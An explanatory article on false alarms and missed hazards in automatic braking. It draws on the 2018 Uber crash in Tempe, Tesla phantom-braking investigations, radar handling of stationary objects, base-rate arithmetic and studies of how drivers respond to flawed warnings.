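# False alarms in automatic braking: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and phantom braking

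## Automatic braking and its two kinds of error

Automatic braking slows or stops a car without any action by the driver. The best-known form is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when the system judges a collision to be imminent. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, 20 carmakers have met the last target of a voluntary pledge to put AEB on at least 95% of the cars, vans and pickups they sell in the United States. These systems can make two kinds of error: braking when there is nothing to brake for, and failing to brake when there is. US regulators have received more than a thousand complaints about Teslas making the first kind of error. Uber's wish to avoid the same error played a part in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

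At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a prototype automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds remained.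 It then held off braking for one second because Uber, concerned about false alarms, had built in a delay. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

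The Tesla complaints concern cars that slowed on open highways with nothing in front of them. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Drivers said their cars slowed rapidly, without warning and at random, often several times in one drive. Many called it phantom braking, a term for any sudden slowing with no visible cause. When the agency closed the case in June 2026, without a recall, it had 1,182 complaints on file and the investigation covered 695,000 cars. A typical complaint described a car losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

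### From sensor to brake

Every automatic braking system has to detect objects, work out which ones matter, and predict whether any will be in the vehicle's path before it can decide whether to brake. The Uber vehicle is a useful example because the NTSB described each step in detail.

Detection depends on three kinds of sensor. Radar sends out radio waves and times their return to measure the distance to an object. Lidar does the same with pulses of laser light. Cameras record images, which software can use to identify features that radar and lidar can't distinguish, such as the colour of a traffic light. Uber's driving system used eight radars, eleven cameras and a single roof-mounted lidar with a range of more than 100 metres. Factory-fitted systems use fewer sensors. Volvo's own emergency braking on the same car model used radar and a camera.

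The software then classifies what the sensors have found. Uber's had four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for anything it could not identify. It next predicted the object's path from its recent positions and a goal, which it assigned according to the object's category and place on the road. For instance, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. A wrong label could therefore produce a wrong prediction even when the sensors had measured the object's position accurately.

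Finally, the software compares the predicted path with the car's own. If the two cross, it must calculate how much braking would prevent a collision. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so it will reach a person standing 50 metres ahead in 2.5 seconds. The steady deceleration needed to stop in time is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. Here that is 400 divided by 100, or 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. If the system waits until the gap is 25 metres, the figure doubles to 8, which is close to the tyres' limit. The Tempe police put the Volvo's average braking capacity at the crash site at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared.

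Early braking is gentler and more likely to work, but it requires the system to predict a pedestrian's movements further ahead. In 2.5 seconds, a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about three and a half metres, most of the width of a lane. Someone now at the kerb may be in front of the car by then, and someone now in the lane may be clear of it. A system that brakes for everyone who might step out will often brake for people who stay where they are, but waiting for certainty will sometimes make it brake too late. Better sensors and forecasts reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because pedestrians can change their minds.

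Factory systems ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards by warning the driver before they brake. A forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration, but does not brake. Because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken stop, engineers can set the warning to trigger sooner. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule that will make AEB compulsory, uses the term AEB to cover this warning, automatic braking when the driver does nothing, and added braking force when the driver brakes too lightly.

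### False alarms, nuisance alarms and misses

A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when a system detects or responds to a hazard that does not exist. For example, a car may brake on a highway because its radar has picked up an overhead sign.

A nuisance alarm is one that its recipient finds unnecessary, whether or not the detector was wrong. Suppose the car ahead slows to turn into a driveway, and the gap closes quickly enough to set off the warning. The sensors have measured everything correctly, but the warning annoys the driver behind, who can see that the other car is about to leave the road.

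In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) tested drivers in a simulator with different kinds of flawed collision warning. Some alarms were random, so drivers could make no sense of them. Others came in situations that the algorithm classified as hazardous but the driver did not. The two kinds had different effects on drivers' trust in the system and compliance with it. In *Unnecessary alarms*, Kass draws on studies that recorded everyday driving, and puts the second kind at about half of all alarms from conventional forward collision systems. A carmaker that counted only its detector's mistakes would therefore overlook many of the alarms that irritate its customers.

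A miss, or false negative, occurs when the detector does not respond to a real hazard or responds too late, as when a car brakes only as it hits a pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, Uber's sensors picked up Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but this still counts as a miss because no useful braking followed.

A system can also fail to detect that its own view has deteriorated. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into collisions in poor visibility involving Teslas with Full Self-Driving, the company's most extensive driver assistance package. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) attributes the alleged defect to the software that should detect this deterioration and warn the driver. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars.

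Unneeded braking startles the people in the car, and it may cause a collision if the driver behind is following too closely to react. The evidence for such collisions is limited. NHTSA identified none from the Tesla complaints. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This pattern is consistent with cars braking when human drivers would not. However, the NTSB did not report why the test cars were slowing or stopped, and human drivers hit the backs of other cars for many reasons.

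The harm from a miss is easier to see. In 2019, according to NHTSA's 2024 rule, 6,272 pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States, and rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed another 1,798 people. Many of the vehicles involved had no automatic braking, so these figures show the size of the hazard rather than how often the technology fails. About 77% of the pedestrian deaths happened in the dark. NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that in preliminary government tests of 2025 models, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

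Although one miss can do far more harm than one false alarm, a system should not necessarily brake at the slightest suspicion, because a car meets harmless objects constantly and real emergencies very rarely.

### Three systems that brake

Drivers and journalists often use "automatic braking" for three different things. The first is factory emergency braking, which stays in the background, whoever or whatever is controlling the speed, and brakes briefly when a crash is close. The second is adaptive cruise control. Once the driver switches it on, it continuously adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and it routinely brakes many times in a journey. The first two are both driver assistance. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers, stresses that the driver remains responsible for the car even when cruise control and automatic steering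 are running together.

The third is an automated driving system, which takes over the whole driving task within some set of conditions, so its braking is part of a larger plan that also covers steering and route. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) places such systems at the far end of a range that runs from simple aids, such as lane departure warnings, to vehicles that need no human backup driver. Uber was working toward such a vehicle, but its prototype still needed an operator on board.

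Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist are all driver assistance systems, but the NTSB remarked that names like these can add to public confusion about how much a car can do by itself.

NHTSA found that the slowing in the Tesla complaints occurred only while cruise control or one of the features built on it was engaged, and it called the problem "separate and distinct" from emergency braking. A Tesla's emergency braking comes with audible and visual collision warnings. In Tempe, the Volvo had left the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. So in neither case did factory emergency braking perform badly. The cases are comparable because the designers of Tesla's cruise control, factory emergency braking and Uber's driving system all face the same choice about how much evidence of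 a hazard to require before the car slows down.

### The NTSB and NHTSA

Two federal agencies, the NTSB and NHTSA, appear in both cases and have different powers. The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation. It investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. It does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. After the Tempe crash, it made recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and NHTSA, which it urged to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles on public roads.

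NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which every new vehicle must meet. The law requires these standards to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. No standard required AEB in 2018, so Uber did not violate any by disabling Volvo's system.

NHTSA also investigates possible defects in vehicles already on the road, often after owners complain. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, which is as far as the Tesla case got, and can then move to a deeper engineering analysis. If it concludes that a defect threatens safety, it can seek a recall. The agency deals with both kinds of error, sometimes in the same document. Its 2024 rule requires cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians in track tests, and the proposal for that rule also included two tests in which cars must not brake hard for a harmless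 object. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving them two more years and asked for data on how often cars brake unnecessarily.

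## Why most alarms about rare hazards are false, and how people respond

Because emergencies are so rare, a detector can be right about nearly every harmless object it meets and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Three quantities determine how often an alarm is real. The base rate, p, is the share of all the situations a detector assesses that contain a real hazard. The hit rate, h, is the share of those hazards to which it responds. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless situations to which it responds. A fraction hp of all situations therefore produces a true alarm, and a fraction f(1 − p) produces a false one. The chance that a given alarm is real is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

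P(hazard | alarm) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for using evidence to revise a probability. The false-alarm rate f is easy to misread. It is the share of harmless situations that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false, so a rate of one in a million does not mean that nearly all alarms are real.

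Suppose a car's braking system makes ten decisions a second and meets one real emergency in every 1,000 hours of driving, or 36 million decisions. If it wrongly brakes once in every million decisions when there is no hazard, it will brake for nothing about 36 times for each real emergency. Even if it never misses an emergency, so that h is 1, only one in 37 of its brakings, or just under 3%, will be for a real one. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience a false braking about once a month and a genuine one about once every three years. For half of the brakings to be genuine, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 36 million.

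This example treats each emergency as a single decision and each false alarm as a separate event. In practice, an emergency lasts for many decisions, so the detector has several chances to catch it, and one confusing road sign can set off a burst of wrong decisions that the driver feels as a single jolt. These details change the numbers, but the rarity of emergencies still lowers the share of alarms that are genuine.

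Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that because car collisions are rare, even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate would give mostly false warnings. They argued that this could make the warnings less effective. Their analysis was mathematical, so it is better evidence of how often alarms will be false than of how drivers will react.

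Air traffic control computers alert controllers when two aircraft may come too close, a rare event. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 such alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. Experts classed 313 of them as false. The proportion varies a good deal by place. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts at American centres that handle aircraft en route.

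On the road, the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on what counts as a hazard. Lees and Lee cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system. It gave about one warning per 100 miles, and a little under half of the warnings were false. That share is much lower than the invented car's, but a warning can be reasonable even when a crash isn't seconds away. Drivers follow too closely far more often than they crash, so the base rate is much higher for a system that warns of close following than for one that brakes only for imminent collisions.

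### Ways to quieten a detector

Engineers can reduce false alarms without improving the sensors, but the system then usually misses more hazards or detects them later. The simplest way is to raise the threshold, the amount of evidence the system requires before it responds. Suppose a higher threshold in the invented car cuts the false-alarm rate to one in ten million and lowers the hit rate from 95% to 80%. False brakings fall from 36 to fewer than four per 1,000 hours, and the share of brakings that are genuine rises from under 3% to about 18%. However, the car now misses 20 of every 100 emergencies instead of five.

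Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for repeated detections. A burst of electrical noise that resembles an obstacle is unlikely to recur a tenth of a second later. If a detector mistakes one harmless reading in a thousand for an obstacle, and its errors are independent, it will be wrong about both of two consecutive harmless readings one time in a million, and about all of three one time in a billion.

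Many errors are not independent, though. A shadow that resembles an obstacle in one camera image will probably resemble one in the next, because neither the shadow nor the software has changed. Suppose each wrong reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. A system that requires ten in a row will still let through about 39% of the false alarms that a single reading would have caused. Waiting helps most when it brings new information, such as an image of the shadow from a different angle after the car has moved.

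At 45 mph, a car travels 20 metres during each second of delay, whether or not the delay removes any errors. If a pedestrian is standing 40 metres ahead when the first reading arrives, the car could stop in time by slowing at 5 metres per second squared. A second later, only 20 metres remain and the car would have to slow at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than the Volvo's brakes could manage at the Tempe crash site. Uber's one-second delay reduced the distance left for braking in the same way.

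A carmaker can also require two sensors to agree before the car brakes. If a radar and a camera each err on one harmless reading in a thousand, and their errors are independent, they will err together only once in a million such readings. But requiring agreement also makes the system miss more real hazards. If each sensor independently detects 95% of hazards, both will detect only about 90%, so misses almost double. Shared causes of error reduce the benefit here too, since debris that looks like a solid obstacle to the camera may also reflect radar strongly.

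Weaker braking doesn't change the number of false alarms, but it makes each one less frightening and less dangerous to a car following close behind. In a real emergency, however, it may not stop the car in time. A car travelling at 45 mph with 25 metres to stop needs to slow at 8 metres per second squared. If the system limited braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle at about 35 mph.

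A system can instead warn the driver and let them decide whether to brake. The driver may see at a glance that the detected obstacle is a shadow. But if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the warning and press the pedal, a car going 45 mph will travel 30 metres before the brakes begin to work. A driver used to reliable automation may not be watching the road at all.

The crudest way to reduce false alarms is to ignore a whole class of objects. This removes every false alarm from that class, along with every real detection. Designers of radar systems have often done some version of this with stationary objects.

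### Why radars discount stationary objects

*Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving*, a review of the technology, explains that automotive radar measures an object's position, the strength of its reflection and its speed relative to the car. Relative speed makes moving traffic easy to pick out. If a car is doing 65 mph and the one ahead is doing 55, the gap closes at 10 mph, and few other things on the road produce that reading. But the gap to every stationary object straight ahead closes at 65 mph, so relative speed alone can't distinguish a broken-down car from a bridge, a sign or a manhole cover.

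Radar could distinguish an overhead sign from a stationary vehicle by position if it measured position finely enough. But many automotive radars, especially older ones, measure direction coarsely, and height least well. If a sign hangs 5 metres above the road and the radar is mounted half a metre above the road, the sign is only 1.7 degrees above the radar's line of travel at a distance of 150 metres. At 50 metres the angle is about 5 degrees, which is easier to distinguish from a car in the lane. But at 65 mph, stopping within 150 metres takes a fairly gentle deceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared, while stopping within 50 metres takes 8.4, close to the tyres' limit. To stop smoothly for a stationary vehicle, the car must therefore decide whether to brake while signs and vehicles are still hard to tell apart.

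The low base rate of real hazards makes this worse. A driver may pass under dozens of signs and bridges on one highway trip and go for months without meeting a stopped car in the lane. If the system braked for even a small fraction of the signs, false alarms would far outnumber real ones.

Carmakers acknowledge both missed obstacles and false alarms in their owner's manuals. In the Baleno manual, Suzuki warns that the radar may not detect stopped or very slow vehicles, and that pedestrian bridges, overpasses and road signs may set the system off. In the Vitara manual, Suzuki also lists toll gates, manhole covers and falling objects as possible triggers. Toyota's list for the Kluger includes low bridges and billboards above an uphill road.

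Ford made this trade-off with a fixed speed threshold. An NHTSA investigation found that the company had designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to any reported stationary object at 62 mph or more, because of the potential for false detections at long range. At lower speeds a car needs less room to stop, so the system can wait until it is closer to an object before deciding whether to respond.

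The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two fatal crashes in which Fords with this kind of cruise control hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, in San Antonio, Texas, when a Chevrolet ahead of it swerved out of the lane to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda, killing the Honda's driver. NTSB investigators found no record of braking or steering by the Ford's driver or the system. They determined that the probable cause was the Ford driver's distraction, which they linked to overreliance on the automation. If the Ford was going at least 62 mph, its cruise control was designed not to slow for the stationary Honda, so only the driver or the separate emergency braking system could have stopped the car.

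A crash in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018 shows the timing in more detail. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot was following a larger vehicle in heavy freeway traffic. The larger vehicle hid a fire truck that stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its lights flashing. According to the car's data, reported in NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the vehicle in front changed lanes three to four seconds before impact. The Tesla's cruise control no longer detected a vehicle to follow and began to accelerate from 21 mph toward its set speed of 80 mph. The Tesla detected a stationary object and sounded a warning only 0.49 seconds before impact. Its emergency brakes did not activate, and it hit the truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt.

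When the warning came, the Tesla was about 7 metres from the truck, too close for any car to stop at that speed. Earlier detection would have made a difference, but the evidence doesn't establish why it came so late. Tesla warned in its manual that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph and when the vehicle ahead moved out of the way. Tesla also told the NTSB that emergency braking required the radar and camera to agree, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the system from recognising a threat. The NTSB pointed to the short time the truck was in view, and it had no camera data to examine. Filtering of stationary objects and the requirement that both sensors agree may each have contributed to the delay.

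### Experiments on false alarms and misses

People who receive many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one, or ignore it. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. It is a drop in compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds. People can also depend on an alarm through reliance, which means feeling free to do something else while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Someone whose alarm never sounds without cause has good reason to obey it, even if it often misses a real hazard.

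In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The main session had 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half with a failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

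False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose alarm caught every failure but often sounded falsely took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose alarm missed most failures and 0.82 for those with no alarm. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. Dixon and colleagues inferred that these students were checking the gauge themselves before answering.

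The false alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to the theory. Students in that group tracked the target less accurately than those with a perfect alarm, even in trials when the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking back at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on how fast students responded when the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have had the broader effect because people notice them at once but may never notice a miss. Interruption is another possible reason, since the alarm prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the one prone to misses only eight.

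These results apply only partly to driving. Failures occurred in half of the trials, but a driver may go years without an emergency. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect, and the students had at least 18 seconds to check each alarm, far longer than a driver has. The experiment also doesn't show that false alarms are worse than misses overall, because missing a failure in the laboratory only meant a wrong answer, whereas a miss on the road can kill someone.

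### Evidence against a simple "cry wolf" effect

The simulator study by Lees and Lee suggests that the number of false alarms matters less than whether drivers can understand them. Sixty-four drivers took part in four groups of 16, and half of each group also did a distracting task on a touchscreen. Two groups had flawed warning systems that each gave 17 alarms, only five of them for real dangers. The remaining 12 came at random for one group, while for the other they accompanied something visible but harmless, such as a parked vehicle shifting position or an oversized one drifting briefly into the lane.

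Drivers braked at 82% of the understandable alarms but at only 35% of the random ones. They rated their trust in the system at 3.8 out of 5 when its false alarms were understandable, 2.5 when they were random, and 3.3 when the system was always accurate. During four real dangers that developed gradually, the group with understandable alarms braked more often than any other, including the group with the accurate system. The group with random alarms slowed less and swerved more. Both flawed systems were wrong 71% of the time, so the number of false alarms alone cannot explain the difference in trust.

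Part of the 82% is a response to the traffic itself, since a driver may brake for a drifting truck with or without an alarm. But drivers who received these alarms braked more often than drivers who met the same harmless events without them. The type of system made no measurable difference in the final event, when a parked car pulled out suddenly. Even random alarms helped somewhat in the gradual dangers, where distracted drivers who received them lifted off the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers with no warning system.

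Evidence from working air traffic controllers supports the same conclusion. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts, 47% of which were false. Control centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, perhaps because they were already watching the aircraft and the alert served as a second check on their judgement. A driver who is looking elsewhere has no such independent view, so these results are weak evidence that the driver would respond as reliably to true alerts.

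### Drivers who switch the systems off

Drivers, unlike the laboratory subjects, can turn the system off. Estimates of how many do so vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things.

The best direct evidence comes from the settings that observers found in cars brought for service at ten dealerships around Washington, DC (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*). Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the 293 cars whose owners could leave it off permanently. Lane departure systems were on in 87% of a larger sample, but only 14% of cars with an audible speeding warning had the sound enabled. Drivers evidently tolerate a system that rarely intervenes much better than one that beeps on ordinary journeys. Convenience also matters, since lane systems were 15% more likely to be on when drivers had to disable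 them through a settings menu instead of by pressing a button.

Surveys tend to give higher figures. In a January 2025 poll of 1,561 British car owners, reported in the consumer organisation Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, 34% said they turned off emergency braking at least some of the time, which includes anyone who did so only once. The American insurer Erie Insurance found that 17% of drivers with the feature turned it off, and 11% turned off forward collision warning. In Australia, the insurer AAMI reported 16% for emergency braking in Suncorp Group's *New AAMI Crash Index research*. But according to Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*, such figures are shares of the roughly one in five drivers who had turned something off, so AAMI's 16% is only about 3% of all the drivers surveyed.

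Among the Australians who had disabled something, 69% called the systems annoying or distracting. Not all of them were complaining about false alarms, since even an accurate speed warning can irritate. People can also dislike particular features and still approve of the systems in general. What Car?'s *Majority of UK drivers feel safer with driver assistance systems, research finds* reports a survey in which 82% of British drivers felt safer with driver assistance and nearly a quarter found it irritating.

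Switching a system off removes its real detections along with its false ones. For emergency braking the loss is substantial, because it can cut rear-end crashes by up to half, according to research that Cox and colleagues review. European rules limit this loss by requiring the system to come back on each time the car starts, according to Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?*. The United States has no equivalent rule in force, and the NTSB found that Ford drivers could disable emergency braking even while using the hands-free system.

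## How Uber's software tracked the pedestrian without seeing a hazard

Even when a braking system is switched on, its software can fail to recognize a hazard that its sensors have detected. The sensors on Uber's test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and the system logged no faults during the trip. But the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. In the intervening 4.4 seconds, the car travelled about 87 metres at an almost constant speed.

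Investigators reconstructed this period from data that Uber supplied. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and the agency's final report. Each entry applies until the next one. Some early news stories, such as one from Fortune (2018), relied on preliminary findings and reported that the software recognised the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
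|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
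| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB report, she covered roughly 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, a brisk walk of about 1.6 metres per second. The car's speed dropped slightly near the end because the system was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, not because it was responding to her.

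### Why the labels kept changing

Labels based on lidar are often unstable at a distance. The self-driving car commentator Brad Templeton (2019), in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, points out that a person walking a bicycle is only a vague cluster of dots to a lidar until the car gets close. Newer systems have the same difficulty. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports a test of lidar units fixed beside the road. The system classified 47 of 48 road users correctly, judged by the dominant label in each track, but an object's label could pass through several classes while the system was still estimating its size. The one error was a cyclist heading straight for the sensor, whose narrow outline resembled a pedestrian's. The researchers suggest using an object's history to steady its label.

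Cameras might have helped, since they are better at telling a person from a vehicle. But every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar, and Templeton notes that the NTSB wrote almost nothing about what the vision software detected. Herzberg becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at night found that a person there could see much farther than the dashcam video suggests.

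In a later crash, as in Tempe, the software detected the objects involved but classified a pedestrian inconsistently and inferred too little about the danger. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco just after a Nissan had struck her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the robotaxi began tracking her 38 seconds before hitting her, but lost the track with two seconds left and classified her only intermittently after that. Its software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not consider that the two might collide.

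### How a new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the goal it had assigned to the object and the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been. At least two positions, a moment apart, are needed to calculate speed and direction from that record. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

This happened almost at once. The radar had estimated Herzberg's speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose velocity it couldn't determine. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed to "vehicle" and her tracking history restarted, so the software predicted that the vehicle would stay still. It kept that label long enough to forecast some movement, but because it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, it predicted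 that she would travel up the left lane, safely beside the car. Over the next second the label switched back and forth, and the software lost her history each time.

Templeton regards this as the real technical error. He argues that self-driving systems misclassify things all the time, and that tracking is supposed to compensate, because a car can follow an object's movement without knowing what the object is. Peter Ladkin, a safety engineer, made a similar point when the first details emerged. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), he wrote that because the software restarted its forecast with each new label, it could not have a general rule for avoiding objects on a collision course, whatever their type. He thought a decent hazard identification process, in which engineers list in advance the ways a system could cause harm, would have caught the flaw.

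But lost history can't be the whole explanation. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. In that second, Herzberg walked about 1.6 metres sideways, more than a third of the lane's width, while the software kept predicting that a bicycle would ride straight along the lane. The software had a history to use by then, so its assumption that bicycles follow their lane apparently outweighed the measured movement. Keeping the history would have helped only if the software also gave it enough weight.

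### Unknown objects and pedestrians away from crosswalks

The software assigned no goal to any object it classed as "other". It treated the object's latest position as fixed and ignored the object unless that position was directly in the car's path. This works well for a traffic cone on the verge, but it meant the software could not detect a conflict with a person walking toward the car's lane until the person was already in it.

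At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed to "other" just as Herzberg was entering the car's lane, and the software treated her as a static object. It planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, it classed her as a bicycle again and predicted that she would ride along the car's lane, when she was actually walking across it. The car could no longer steer around her, so the software detected an emergency and began its one-second hold on braking.

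Uber's software also gave pedestrians a goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, a rule that many reports got wrong. It could still predict from someone's measured velocity that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it continuously classed them as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* instead reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) wrote that Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The NTSB's wording made the rule easy to misread, because its automation report attributed the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk. However, its final report also states that the system could identify pedestrians but could not give them a goal of jaywalking.

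Templeton, who had made the same mistake, corrected it after the NTSB's hearing. He argues that the software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, probably because she was walking a bicycle, so the crosswalk rule played no role in the crash. The NTSB nonetheless lists the rule among its reasons for the failed prediction. Templeton is right about the sequence of events, since a rule for pedestrians can't affect an object with a different label. But an occasional correct label would not have saved her, because the rule would have prevented a goal of crossing from being assigned to her, and the software would have had too little history to infer one.

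### A collision course that needed no label

The software could have predicted a collision with Herzberg without classifying her. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away. The lanes were 4.1 metres wide, so anyone walking straight across at a steady pace between about 1.1 and 2.1 metres per second would have been in the car's lane when it arrived. A rough estimate of her speed would have been enough to identify the danger. At that point, the car could have stopped in time with fairly gentle braking of 2.7 metres per second squared. By the time the software detected the emergency, stopping in time required more than 8 metres per second squared.

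Forecasts that assume constant velocity are crude, but they can be useful over a few seconds. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) used one as a baseline for testing more complex methods on recorded traffic. After three seconds, it was off by 2.79 metres on average, less than the width of a lane on Mill Avenue.

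Shah and colleagues also compared two forecasting programs with nearly the same design. One used only measurements such as position, while the other also received the probability of each class, such as 60% bicycle and 30% pedestrian. The best of five sample forecasts was off by an average of 1.54 metres after three seconds with the first program and 1.36 metres with the second. The gain is modest, but software that works with probabilities doesn't have to replace one firm label with another whenever the evidence shifts slightly, as Uber's software did.

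### Did the design also reduce false alarms?

Each of Uber's rules could have made the ride smoother. Ignoring unknown objects outside the car's path avoids braking for bushes, drifting bags and puffs of exhaust. If the software doesn't expect pedestrians to cross between crosswalks, it won't slow for everyone standing near the kerb. Discarding an object's history when its label changes could help when the label switches from "vehicle" to "bicycle" because a cyclist has emerged from behind a parked van. If the software joined the cyclist's position to the van's, it would calculate a sudden movement that never took place.

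These are inferences about what the rules could do. The NTSB does not document that Uber adopted the rules for this purpose, and reports that Uber cited concern about false alarms only to explain the one-second delay.

In May 2018, the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Uber executives blamed the crash on software that was too inclined to dismiss objects in the car's path. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent...*, summarised the report and described the problem as one of tuning. Uber declined to comment on the specifics while the NTSB was investigating.

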